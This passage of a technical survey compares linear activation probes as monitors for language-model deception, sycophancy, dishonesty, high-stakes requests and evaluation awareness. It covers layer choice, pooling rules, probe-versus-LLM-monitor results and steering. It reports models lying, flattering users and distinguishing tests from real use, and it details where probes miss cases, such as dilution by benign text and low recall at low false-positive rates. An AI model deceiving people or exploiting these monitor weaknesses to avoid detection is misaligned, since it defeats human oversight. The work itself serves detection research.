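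The result may not carry over to every model or task. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, the tendency to summarise a statement at its punctuation depended more on context. Maheswaran and Desarkar had less success with patching for emotions, since they had to replace activations in several consecutive layers to change the answer. This worked well in the residual stream, but rarely when they replaced the attention or feed-forward outputs of five consecutive layers. These findings fit with many layers contributing to the information, which is another reason to read the residual stream.

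### Pooling rules

If the evidence can be anywhere in a text, the probe has to read many tokens and combine them. Let $x_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of $T$, and $s_t = w \cdot x_t$ its score. The last column of the table shows what each rule gives for a four-token text with scores 0, 0, 4 and 0.

| Pooling rule | Score of the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_T$ | 0 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ | 1 |
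| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 4 |
| Softmax, with $\phi = 5$ | $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, where $\alpha_t = e^{s_t/\phi} / \sum_u e^{s_u/\phi}$ | 1.7 |
| Attention | $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, where $\alpha_t = e^{q \cdot x_t} / \sum_u e^{q \cdot x_u}$ | between 0 and 4, depending on $q$ |

Softmax pooling is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. It gives more weight to tokens with higher scores, and a very large constant $\phi$ gives the mean while a very small one gives the maximum. In attention pooling, the probe learns a second vector $q$ that sets each token's weight, separately from the direction $w$ that sets its score. A high-scoring token can therefore get little weight, but the text's score is no longer a linear function of the activations.

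Averaging token scores dilutes short passages. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 reveal the behaviour, they get only 1% of the weight. Taking the maximum causes more false alarms on long harmless texts, because more tokens give more chances of a high score. If the token scores of ordinary text were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest would average 1.5 in a text of 10 tokens and 3.2 in a text of 1,000. Last-token pooling works only if the model has moved the relevant information to that position.

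The best tokens to read therefore depend on where the evidence is. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the replies share a template and differ only in the answer at the end, such as a country, and last-token probes did best. Their attention probe also learned to focus on the end of the reply. In one example, it put 38% of its weight on the word that repeats the user's false answer.

Sadeghi and Becker found a similar dependence. Compared with reading the last token, averaging over tokens lowered AUROC by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness. It raised AUROC by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment, which is spread over a whole review, but these gains were not statistically significant. Taking the maximum lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six combinations of model and task. But they had computed that direction from last tokens only and applied it to every token, so the loss mainly shows that a direction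 fitted at one position may not work at others. A direction fitted on all tokens might have done better.

### The high-stakes study

McKenzie and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of pooling rules, as part of a study of whether probes could replace compute-intensive monitors. They needed training texts whose stakes were not obvious from single words. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too much on telltale vocabulary. Instead, they had it write pairs of situations, then messages that a person in each situation might send, in four languages and various tones, lengths and styles. They also removed texts that a word-count classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial", which left about 8,000 messages.

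The test data came from six existing collections, each balanced between high and low stakes: 2,984 conversations with a chat assistant, 1,513 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, 734 dialogues that involve software tools, 604 medical reports, 540 texts about mental health and 86 doctor-patient conversations. Four of these also had a separate development set for design choices.

Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with only small differences between them. Last-token pooling was consistently poor. The maximum, and the maximum of a 40-token running average, did relatively well only on the doctor–patient conversations, where a few specific words may be enough to classify the conversation. McKenzie and colleagues chose attention pooling for their later experiments because it had the highest average on the development sets, and they kept it even though softmax did slightly better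 on the test sets. With little training data, mean pooling did better than attention or softmax pooling.

Attention probes did slightly better on larger models. Mean AUROC on the test sets was 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.916 for Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers also used the Llama models as monitors by asking them directly whether a conversation was high-stakes. The 8B model scored 0.877, slightly below its probe, and the 70B model scored 0.929, slightly above its probe. Another table in the paper gives 0.916 and 0.970 for the same monitors, which would put both ahead of the probes. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best monitor detected 55%.

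The difference in computation is much larger. An attention probe uses activations that Llama-3.3-70B computes anyway and adds about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication for each of 8,192 numbers in each of two vectors. A monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, a million times as many, and one with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion.

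A probe and a language-model monitor can also work together. McKenzie and colleagues scored every text with the probe, sent the texts with scores closest to the median to a monitor, and averaged the two scores for those texts. When the monitor was a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for the task, sending it 40% of the texts was as accurate as running it on all of them. No combination beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter monitor. The researchers don't recommend this exact rule for real use. It depends on balanced data, because if only one request in a thousand were high-stakes, nearly all the texts around the median would be ordinary.

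A small amount of labelled data from the intended setting improved the probes considerably. Adding as few as 32 examples from the development sets helped, and with more examples the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter monitor. The monitors were not trained on this extra data.

The learned weights in attention pooling reduce the dilution that affects averaging, but they don't remove it. The probe scored a request for instructions on harassing people lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona. The probe can also put its weight on the wrong words. In one text, "jammer" had a high stakes score, but the probe gave most of its weight to "research" and "purposes" and rated the text low-stakes. It also flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not when the word "emergency" was removed.

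### A model that needed a different reading

A token position that works for several models can fail for another. Heidari and colleagues computed a difference of means from 16 pairs of prompts, reading the activations at the last token of each prompt. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In five of their six models, the separation peaked in the early-to-middle layers or later. In Nemotron-49B, a model that Nvidia derived from Llama, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the first few layers and close to chance in all later layers.

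Heidari and colleagues therefore added a second reading for this model, which averages the score over all tokens of the prompt. From the middle layers onwards, this average separated test prompts from ordinary ones, but its AUROC was about 0.3, which means it tended to rank them in the wrong order. Reversing the sign would give 0.7, but knowing to reverse it requires labels from the new data. The sign and threshold they had set on two other benchmarks, one of maths problems and one of common misconceptions, gave below-chance accuracy on the honesty benchmark used as the test. The information was present at other tokens, but this direction did not capture it in a form that transferred between benchmarks. Heidari and colleagues suggest that Nvidia's additional training may have spread the signal over more tokens, but they did not test this.

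### When to combine layers

If no single layer is clearly best, a probe can use several. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this in their probes for sabotage, which read six layers at depths from 0.3 to 0.9. In the simplest version, they fit a separate linear probe at each layer $\ell$, with the score

$$s_\ell(x) = \frac{w_\ell \cdot h_\ell(x)}{\kappa_\ell} + b_\ell.$$

The constant $\kappa_\ell$ is the typical length of the activations at that layer. Dividing by it keeps layers with long activation vectors from having an outsized effect.

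Combining layers helps more when they make different mistakes. Suppose that six layers separate the classes equally well and that, within each class, their scores are normally distributed with the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two layers. Averaging the six scores leaves the gap between the class means unchanged and multiplies the within-class variance by $(1+5\rho)/6$. If each layer has an AUROC of 0.85, the average reaches 0.86 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.91 at $\rho = 0.5$. Adjacent layers are probably closer to $\rho = 0.9$, so it makes sense to spread the layers out, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do.

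Combining layers is also useful when one probe has to cover behaviours that are best detected at different depths, or when there are too few validation examples to choose a layer reliably. When single-layer probes perform about equally well across a wide range of layers, as in Sadeghi and Becker's sweep, the gain from combining them may not justify storing six times as many activations.

### Making the choices without the test data

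1. Set the test data aside, including any out-of-distribution sets, and decide on the measure of accuracy.
2. List the tokens where the behaviour could show, leaving out formatting markers and any tokens that give away the label.
3. Store the residual stream at every fourth or fifth layer, from about a quarter to nine tenths of the model's depth. Use the same prompt format as in the intended application.
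4. Compare layers, pooling rules and penalties together by cross-validation. Keep both texts of a pair in the same part. If the training data cover several topics or formats, hold out a whole topic or format at a time, because this penalises directions that work on only one of them.
5. If several options are within the margin of error, take a layer from the middle of the plateau and the simplest pooling rule, or average a few widely spaced layers.
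6. Refit the chosen probe on all the training data, fix its sign and threshold using separate validation data, and run it on the test data once. A sweep over layers on the test data can still be informative afterwards, provided that the headline figure stays the one from the layer chosen beforehand.

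## Which method classifies more accurately?

For a given layer and choice of tokens, a probe's accuracy depends on how one computes its direction, and no method is always the most accurate. Logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant are usually more accurate than the difference of means when labels are plentiful and the test texts resemble the training texts. On new kinds of text, the difference of means is sometimes more accurate than they are and sometimes less.

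### Model size

In an early study, Marks and Tegmark compared methods for classifying statements as true or false. They trained each probe on one kind of statement, such as sentences about which country a city is in, and averaged its accuracy over the other datasets, which included Spanish vocabulary and facts about companies. In LLaMA-2-7B, the difference of means was less accurate than both logistic regression and contrast-consistent search. In the 13B and 70B models, the three methods were about equally accurate. For example, after training on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, every method correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words in both larger models.

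They attribute this to larger models representing truth more abstractly, so that true and false statements differ in the same way across topics. In the 7B model, the main axes of variation separated number statements by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". Such variation adds noise to difference-of-means scores, but logistic regression can partly subtract it. This may be why the difference of means trailed only in the smallest model.

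The evidence for a rule about size is weak, because it comes from three models of one family and one result from the 70B model doesn't fit. In that model, the difference of means did poorly after training on city statements and their negations, although it did well after training on the number statements. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this. They also tested the Fisher discriminant only on held-out statements from the training dataset, so the comparison doesn't show how it performs on new topics.

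### Harder questions and untruthful answers

A probe for truth would be most useful on questions that people can't answer, but people can label only the easier ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test of this situation in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high.

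The probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to find the correct answers to the hardest quarter of Bob's. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each probe achieved:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor, an average AUROC of 0.53, comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels. The ceiling, 0.87, comes from a probe trained on the correct labels in Alice's prompts. The difference of means recovered 69% of the gap between them, logistic regression 68% and the Fisher discriminant 60%. One percentage point of the gap is 0.003 in AUROC, so the first two methods were practically tied. Logistic regression did best, at 75%, when it used two activations for each question, one after each possible answer. The difference of means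 recovered 72% from the same pairs.

The first version of this study reported that the difference of means generalised best. In the revised version, it still generalises best when only the difficulty changes, from Alice's easy questions to her hard ones, but not when only the name changes, from Alice to Bob.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The difference of means was ahead on all five arithmetic tasks, recovering 68% of the gap on subtraction compared with 51% for logistic regression. Logistic regression was ahead on four others, such as deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, where it recovered 83% compared with 65%. (On the remaining two tasks, the floor and ceiling were too close together for the percentages to mean much.)

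How the model was trained also mattered. Most experiments used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. When Mallen and colleagues instead retrained all the weights, logistic regression recovered 63% and the difference of means 57%.

The difference of means transferred well but did relatively poorly on held-out questions of the kind it was trained on, so cross-validation on the easy questions would have underrated it. To explain the transfer, Mallen and colleagues cite a proof by Belrose that the difference of means has a positive dot product with every direction that separates the classes. This follows quickly from the definitions, since $w \cdot (\mu^+ - \mu^-)$ is the gap between the two classes' average scores on $w$. But it guarantees only that the difference of means is less than 90 degrees from each separating direction, which is compatible with very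 low accuracy.

A change of writing style can also favour the difference of means. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares probes trained on textbook-style medical questions, using the same layer and held-out facts for both methods. The difference of means did better on clinical notes, whose shorthand is the furthest from textbook prose. The paper suggests that the L2 penalty makes logistic regression rely too much on the textbook style, but a stronger penalty moves logistic regression towards the difference of means. It is more likely that logistic regression fitted correlations specific to textbook prose despite the penalty.

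### One model and three behaviours

These studies used different models, tokens and measures, so we can't tell which difference affected the ranking. Bajwa and Poesio kept more of them constant. They tested difference of means and logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for deception, high-stakes requests and sycophancy. They applied each method to the last token's activations and to the average over tokens, which gave four probes. A fifth probe combined logistic regression with attention pooling. Attention pooling has no difference-of-means version because it learns the token weights and the classifier together.

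For each behaviour, all five probes used the same layer and training texts. The deception probes were tested on the short AI Liar dialogues and the longer Roleplaying ones, and the probes for high-stakes requests were tested on real conversations with a chat assistant. The sycophancy probes were trained on replies about cities, translations, companies and general claims, then tested on replies about arithmetic. The table gives the AUROCs on these new kinds of text.

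| Probe | AI Liar (54 texts) | Roleplaying (742) | Both deception sets | High-stakes (2,984) | Sycophancy (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, average | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, average | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
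| Logistic regression, attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

Logistic regression on averaged tokens was the best probe for both deception and high-stakes requests, but the result for high-stakes requests is more reliable. On those requests, its 95% confidence interval (0.76 to 0.79) doesn't overlap with that of the best difference-of-means probe (0.72 to 0.75). For deception, the intervals of the best two probes overlap (0.69 to 0.76 and 0.66 to 0.73).

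The combined deception score also mostly reflects performance on Roleplaying, because 87% of the text pairs its AUROC compares are both from Roleplaying and only 0.5% are both from AI Liar. On AI Liar alone, the difference of means on averaged tokens had the highest AUROC, but 54 texts are too few to distinguish its 0.992 from 0.989 or 0.974.

The last-token difference of means did best on sycophancy. Its lead over the other probes was larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where it detected 20% of the sycophantic replies and the others detected 2% to 5%.

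Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers using the difference of means, which slightly favours that method in the comparison. Logistic regression still did better on two behaviours, so this bias can't explain those results. It could have contributed to the result for sycophancy, although the two last-token probes scored almost the same (0.976 and 0.975) on held-out replies like those in training.

### Why the ranking reverses for sycophancy

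The reversal is partly because the evidence appears in different places. In the sycophancy data, it is in the answer at the end of a fixed template, such as the 5 in "I think 18 − 12 = 5", while in a high-stakes conversation it can be anywhere.

Whether a probe uses only the last token's score or averages the scores of all tokens can change its AUROC considerably. Suppose a probe reads 11 tokens and, within each class, the token scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If only the last token's score differs between the classes, by 2 on average, using that score alone gives an AUROC of $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) = 0.92$. Averaging all 11 scores reduces the gap to 2/11 but the standard deviation only to $1/\sqrt{11}$, so the AUROC falls to 0.67. If instead every token's score differs by 0.5 on average, the last token alone gives 0.64 and the average gives 0.88.

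Averaging lowered the score for the difference of means from 0.879 to 0.802, a smaller loss than calculated. The words of a shared template vary little between replies, so they add less noise than assumed in the calculation.

Where the evidence appears explains why last-token probes did best on sycophancy, but not why the difference of means beat logistic regression among them. For all three behaviours, the gap between the two methods depended on the pooling rule. With averaged tokens, logistic regression was ahead by 0.02 to 0.05 on every test set except AI Liar. With the last token, the difference of means was ahead on every set except the high-stakes conversations, where the two were level, and its lead ranged from 0.03 on sycophancy to 0.14 on AI Liar.

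One possible reason is that the last token can be quite different in training and testing. The deception probes were trained on truncated statements, which ended mid-sentence, but tested on complete answers. Logistic regression may have fitted correlations that exist only at mid-sentence words, whereas an average over a whole passage probably changes less. The high-stakes results are consistent with this explanation. Last-token logistic regression led by 0.968 to 0.885 on held-out requests like those in training, but lost its lead on real conversations. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, and it explains the sycophancy results less well, because the training and test replies there share a format.

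Another weakness of the sycophancy ranking is that the five AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88 could partly measure how well each probe detects agreement rather than sycophancy. If honest agreements are as common among the arithmetic replies as in the training data, a detector of agreement alone would score about 0.86 on these replies too. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test sycophantic replies against honest agreements alone.

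### When activations vary for many other reasons

Correcting for covariance should help most when the texts differ in many ways unrelated to the label. For example, the prompts in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study of conflicting instructions combine the 41 types of conflict with five styles of system prompt, five styles of user message and 50 tasks, and each instruction appears in both roles. All of this affects the activation that the probe classifies.

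Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts, so Balp-Straffon and colleagues discarded enough of the other cases to balance the two outcomes. At its best layer, the difference of means had a balanced accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the Fisher discriminant. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 0.5.

A classifier given only the type of conflict, the two styles and which instruction was in which role, without any activations, reached 0.80. The difference of means reached 0.81, so it added almost nothing to what one could predict from a description of the prompt, while the Fisher discriminant added 17 points. The Fisher discriminant did nearly as well in two other models, reaching 0.951 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.930 in gpt-oss-20b, which were 20 and 16 points above the same kind of baseline.

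The gap between the Fisher discriminant and logistic regression is harder to interpret, because the two should converge with enough data and similar variation in both classes. Each logistic regression probe was trained on about 4,000 activations (four fifths of 5,000), fewer than the 4,096 dimensions. The result therefore depends on the penalty, and a different penalty might have closed some of the gap. Each method also used its own best layer, which was layer 14 for the difference of means, 20 for logistic regression and 26 for the Fisher discriminant.

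Yao and colleagues found a smaller advantage for trained probes in telling rhetorical questions from genuine requests for information. They classified each question from its last-token activation in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.3-70B, reduced to 64 principal components. On questions from Twitter, logistic regression and a support vector machine reached AUROCs of about 0.85 to 0.9, compared with about 0.8 for the difference of means. On questions from Reddit, the trained probes reached 0.8 to 0.85, only slightly more than the difference of means. Both models are large, so the near-tie that Marks and Tegmark found in large models doesn't hold for every task.

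When Yao and colleagues trained on one site and tested on the other, AUROC fell modestly, to around 0.7 to 0.8. The difference of means scored in about the same range as the trained probes.

Methods with similar AUROCs flagged partly different texts. Yao and colleagues compared the 20% of questions that each method ranked as most rhetorical. The two sets shared only about 40% of their members (a Jaccard index of about 0.25), where random rankings would share 20%. At the bottom of the ranking, the sets shared about two thirds of their members (a Jaccard index of about 0.5). A monitoring system that reviews only the highest-scoring texts could therefore catch quite different cases depending on the method, even if the AUROCs were equal.

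### Tests that are too easy to rank the methods

A tie can also mean that the task was too easy. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared directions for separating reasoning problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model. The 400 texts came from two collections of maths problems and two of trivia. The difference of means and logistic regression each had an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99.75%.

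But a classifier based only on word frequencies reached 0.991 on the same texts, since maths problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary. Nabi had already matched the two groups for text length, because length alone gave an AUROC of 0.994 in an earlier version of the data. A test this easy can't show whether one direction classifies better than another. AxBench, where the difference of means and a trained linear probe were also level, has a milder form of the same problem.

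### How many labelled examples are available

The difference of means estimates only two averages, so it should lose less accuracy than logistic regression when labels are scarce. The results on rhetorical questions fit this expectation. The trained probes had a clear advantage over the difference of means on the Twitter data, with 3,200 training texts, and a small one on the Reddit data, with 384. But the two datasets also differ in text length, topic and annotation, so the number of labels is only one possible cause.

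Training examples are often scarce for only one class. For instance, a developer may have thousands of examples of ordinary behaviour but only a handful of confirmed deception. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether it is better to train on all the ordinary examples (negatives) or on a balanced set. The tasks were detecting spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, with up to 1,750 negatives, and detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on the MASK benchmark, with up to 340.

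With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the negatives instead of an equally small number raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

The error in a difference of means shows why the benefit fades. If activations in both classes have covariance $\Sigma$, the covariance of the error in the estimated direction is

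$$\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)\Sigma,$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With 5 of each, the factor is 0.40. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives it is 0.20, the same as for 10 of each. For this method, even an unlimited supply of negatives is worth no more than doubling a balanced training set.

Suppose activations vary equally in 100 independent dimensions and the class averages are 3 standard deviations apart. The expected AUROC is then roughly 0.82 with 5 positives and 5 negatives, and 0.88 with 5 positives and 1,750 negatives. With 100 positives, increasing the negatives from 100 to 1,750 raises it only from 0.973 to 0.978. Real activations don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the pattern matches what Tyagi and Heimersheim found.

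They did not test the difference of means itself. Their closest method compares an activation's cosine similarity to the two class averages, $\bar{a}^+$ and $\bar{a}^-$:

$$\cos(x, \bar{a}^+) - \cos(x, \bar{a}^-) = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} \cdot \left(\frac{\bar{a}^+}{\lVert \bar{a}^+ \rVert} - \frac{\bar{a}^-}{\lVert \bar{a}^- \rVert}\right)$$

If the two averages have the same length, this is a difference-of-means score for activations rescaled to length 1. They left the difference of means and the Fisher discriminant to future work. The Fisher discriminant seems well suited here because the many negatives could provide most of the information about within-class covariance, if the positives vary in a similar way.

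Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write more spam emails based on the few real ones. Doubling the positives with these emails raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling them with real ones. Multiplying the positives by ten or twenty generally made the results worse, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails. The cosine method got much worse, since many similar emails can skew a class average. The difference of means presumably has the same weakness.

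Training on more negatives did not clearly improve accuracy on a new kind of text. When the spam probes classified text messages instead of emails, training with all the negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives and lowered it by 0.011 with 50 to 150. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell slightly in both cases.

### Which conditions favour which method

The best-supported conclusion is that correcting for covariance improves accuracy on texts like those in training, if labels are plentiful and the texts vary in many unrelated ways. The experiments on conflicting instructions and on Twitter questions support this, as do Sadeghi and Becker's regularised directions and the theory for Gaussian classes. With only a few hundred labels, the difference of means is nearly as accurate, but the evidence for this is weaker because it comes from the Reddit questions and from AxBench, where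 word counts alone did well.

Neither logistic regression nor the difference of means is reliably more accurate on new kinds of text. Logistic regression did better on role-played lies and real high-stakes conversations, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues preferred it for detecting deception in Llama-3.3-70B. The difference of means did better on clinical notes, harder questions and sycophantic arithmetic. These differences are often small compared with the effect of the new data. On high-stakes requests, the two methods were 0.04 apart with averaged tokens, while all five probes scored 0.20 to 0.28 lower on real conversations than on familiar requests.

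The apparent link between last-token reading and the difference of means comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, so it is still a hypothesis. It is easy to check on other models because both methods can use the same stored activations.

The table lists the main comparisons. For Bajwa and Poesio, it gives the best probe of each type. The figures are AUROCs unless another measure is given in the row.

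| Study and task | Model | Test texts | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Fisher discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark, truth | LLaMA-2-7B | New topics | Lower | Higher | Not tested |
| Marks and Tegmark, truth | LLaMA-2-13B and 70B | New topics | About equal | About equal | Not tested |
| Mallen and colleagues, truth (share of gap recovered) | Eight models, 410M to 12B | Harder questions, untruthful answers | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
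| Bajwa and Poesio, deception | Llama-3.1-8B | New kinds of dialogue | 0.696 | 0.722 | Not tested |
| Bajwa and Poesio, high-stakes requests | Llama-3.1-8B | Real conversations | 0.737 | 0.774 | Not tested |
| Bajwa and Poesio, sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | New topic, same template | 0.879 | 0.861 | Not tested |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues, conflicting instructions (balanced accuracy) | Llama-3.1-8B | Same kind as in training | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
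| Yao and colleagues, rhetorical questions on Twitter | Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B | Same kind as in training | About 0.8 | 0.85–0.9 | Not tested |
| Yao and colleagues, rhetorical questions on Reddit | Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B | Same kind as in training | Slightly lower | 0.8–0.85 | Not tested |
| Nabi, reasoning or factual recall | Qwen3-0.6B | Same kind as in training | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |

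## Does the direction that detects a behaviour also drive it?

A classifier can be accurate even if the model never uses the direction that the classifier reads. Suppose a model writes slightly more formally whenever it lies. A probe could detect the lies from the formality alone, and a high AUROC on similar data would not reveal this. If the developer then trained the model to write casually, the probe would miss lies that the model still told. A direction that the model uses to produce the behaviour should be more reliable. Steering experiments test whether a direction affects the behaviour, and in most of them the best detector was not the direction that changed the behaviour most.

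### The normalised indirect effect

Marks and Tegmark tested whether their truth directions could make LLaMA-2 models treat false statements as true. Each prompt contained two statements about Spanish words, labelled TRUE or FALSE, and then a third without a label. They recorded the model's probability of answering TRUE minus its probability of answering FALSE. Let $PD^+$ be the average of this difference for true statements and $PD^-$ the average for false ones. They then added a vector $\theta$ to the activations at the end of each false statement, where their patching experiment had found an effect, and measured the new average, $PD^-_*$. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the original gap that the push closes:

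$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

Suppose the average is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the push raises the average for false statements to 0.5. The NIE is then $(0.5+0.6)/(0.8+0.6) = 0.79$. An NIE of 0 means the push had no effect, and 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. A negative value means the push had the opposite of the intended effect. To make the model call true statements false, one subtracts $\theta$ and swaps the two classes in the formula.

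Marks and Tegmark scale each push so that, by the probe's own scoring, it turns the average false statement into the average true one. For the difference of means, $\delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, the push is $\delta$ itself. For a probe with weights $w$ it is

$$\theta = \frac{w \cdot \delta}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w, \qquad \lVert\theta\rVert = \lVert\delta\rVert\cos(w,\delta).$$

The table gives the NIE for three of their five training sets.

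| Training texts | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
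| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The probes trained on true and false statements classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy can't explain the large gap in the 13B model. The gap is much smaller in the 70B model, where logistic regression is slightly better at making the model treat true statements as false.

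Part of the gap could come from the scaling. If $w$ and $\delta$ have a cosine similarity of 0.1, the logistic regression push is only a tenth as long as the difference of means. But if the model's later layers used the probe's weights to read truth, the two pushes would have the same effect, because $w \cdot \theta = w \cdot \delta$. The 13B results suggest that the later layers don't use those weights, but they don't show that a longer push in the same direction would also fail.

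The last two rows show why a high NIE on one dataset isn't enough to determine whether a direction represents truth or text probability. These probes were trained on text without factual content that ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token, and they did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. Yet the difference of means from this text steered the 13B model well. Truth and text probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so a push towards "likely" may work much like a push towards "true".

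*Inference-Time Intervention* had already compared the same kinds of direction on attention heads. Bajwa and Poesio report that the difference of means clearly beat logistic regression and contrast-consistent search in that comparison. Marks and Tegmark also tested directions on statements of a different kind from those in the training data.

### Comparing directions at the same side effect

A longer push changes more of everything the model does, so a fair comparison has to hold something constant. Sadeghi and Becker hold the side effect on unrelated text constant. They compare the model's next-token probabilities without the push, $p_0$, and with it, $p_T$, on a set $N$ of 200 neutral sentences:

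$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N}\sum_v p_0(v \mid x)\log\frac{p_0(v \mid x)}{p_T(v \mid x)}$$

Here $v$ runs over all possible next tokens, and $K = 0$ means the push changes nothing. They measure each direction's steering effect at the same small $K$. For truthfulness, the effect is the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after a review followed by the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

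They measured this along their family of directions, from the covariance-corrected end to the difference of means. On truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$, which was close to the best detector, moved the answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means. No direction steered clearly better than the difference of means. On sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means (99–111% of its effect), and an intermediate direction did 27–56% better.

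The sentiment result depended on the texts used. Sadeghi and Becker had computed the directions from the first 120 words of each review but steered on prompts with only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. They therefore repeated the experiment with matching texts for both steps. The table gives the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$ as a percentage of the effect of the difference of means.

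| Task | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 54% |

The 130% for Gemma is mostly due to a weaker difference of means, whose effect fell by two thirds when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. The low sentiment figures should also be read with caution, because the best settings for detecting sentiment in the matched texts were between $3\tau$ and $32\tau$, not $\tau$. The advantage of an intermediate direction on sentiment disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. But in all six combinations of model and task, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best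 direction for detection was.

A simple approximation, that only the part of the push along $\delta$ affects the behaviour, predicts the shape of the curve well in all six cases (correlations of 0.91 to 1.00). Under this approximation, a direction's effect relative to the difference of means is its cosine similarity with $\delta$ multiplied by how much harder one can push along it at the same $K$. At $\lambda = \tau$, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the push at the same $K$ could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The approximation underestimates the effect of the intermediate sentiment directions in Llama and Qwen, so other components of the push must have some influence too. These effects are measured as shifts in likelihood, which need not change the model's answer.

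### Belrose's argument for the difference of means

Mallen and colleagues cite a proof by Belrose that the difference of means is the best direction to push in the worst case. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the proof on its blog as part of a broader argument about steering.

The argument assumes that the model has its own version of the concept, which it computes from the activation as a linear score $\eta(x) = \beta \cdot x + \alpha$, with $\beta$ unknown. The researchers' labels may be noisy or may describe a slightly different concept. The only assumed link between the labels and the model's concept is that $\eta$ predicts the labels better than any constant, as measured by a convex loss function that never increases when the score rises on a positive example or falls on a negative one. Cross-entropy and hinge loss both meet these conditions.

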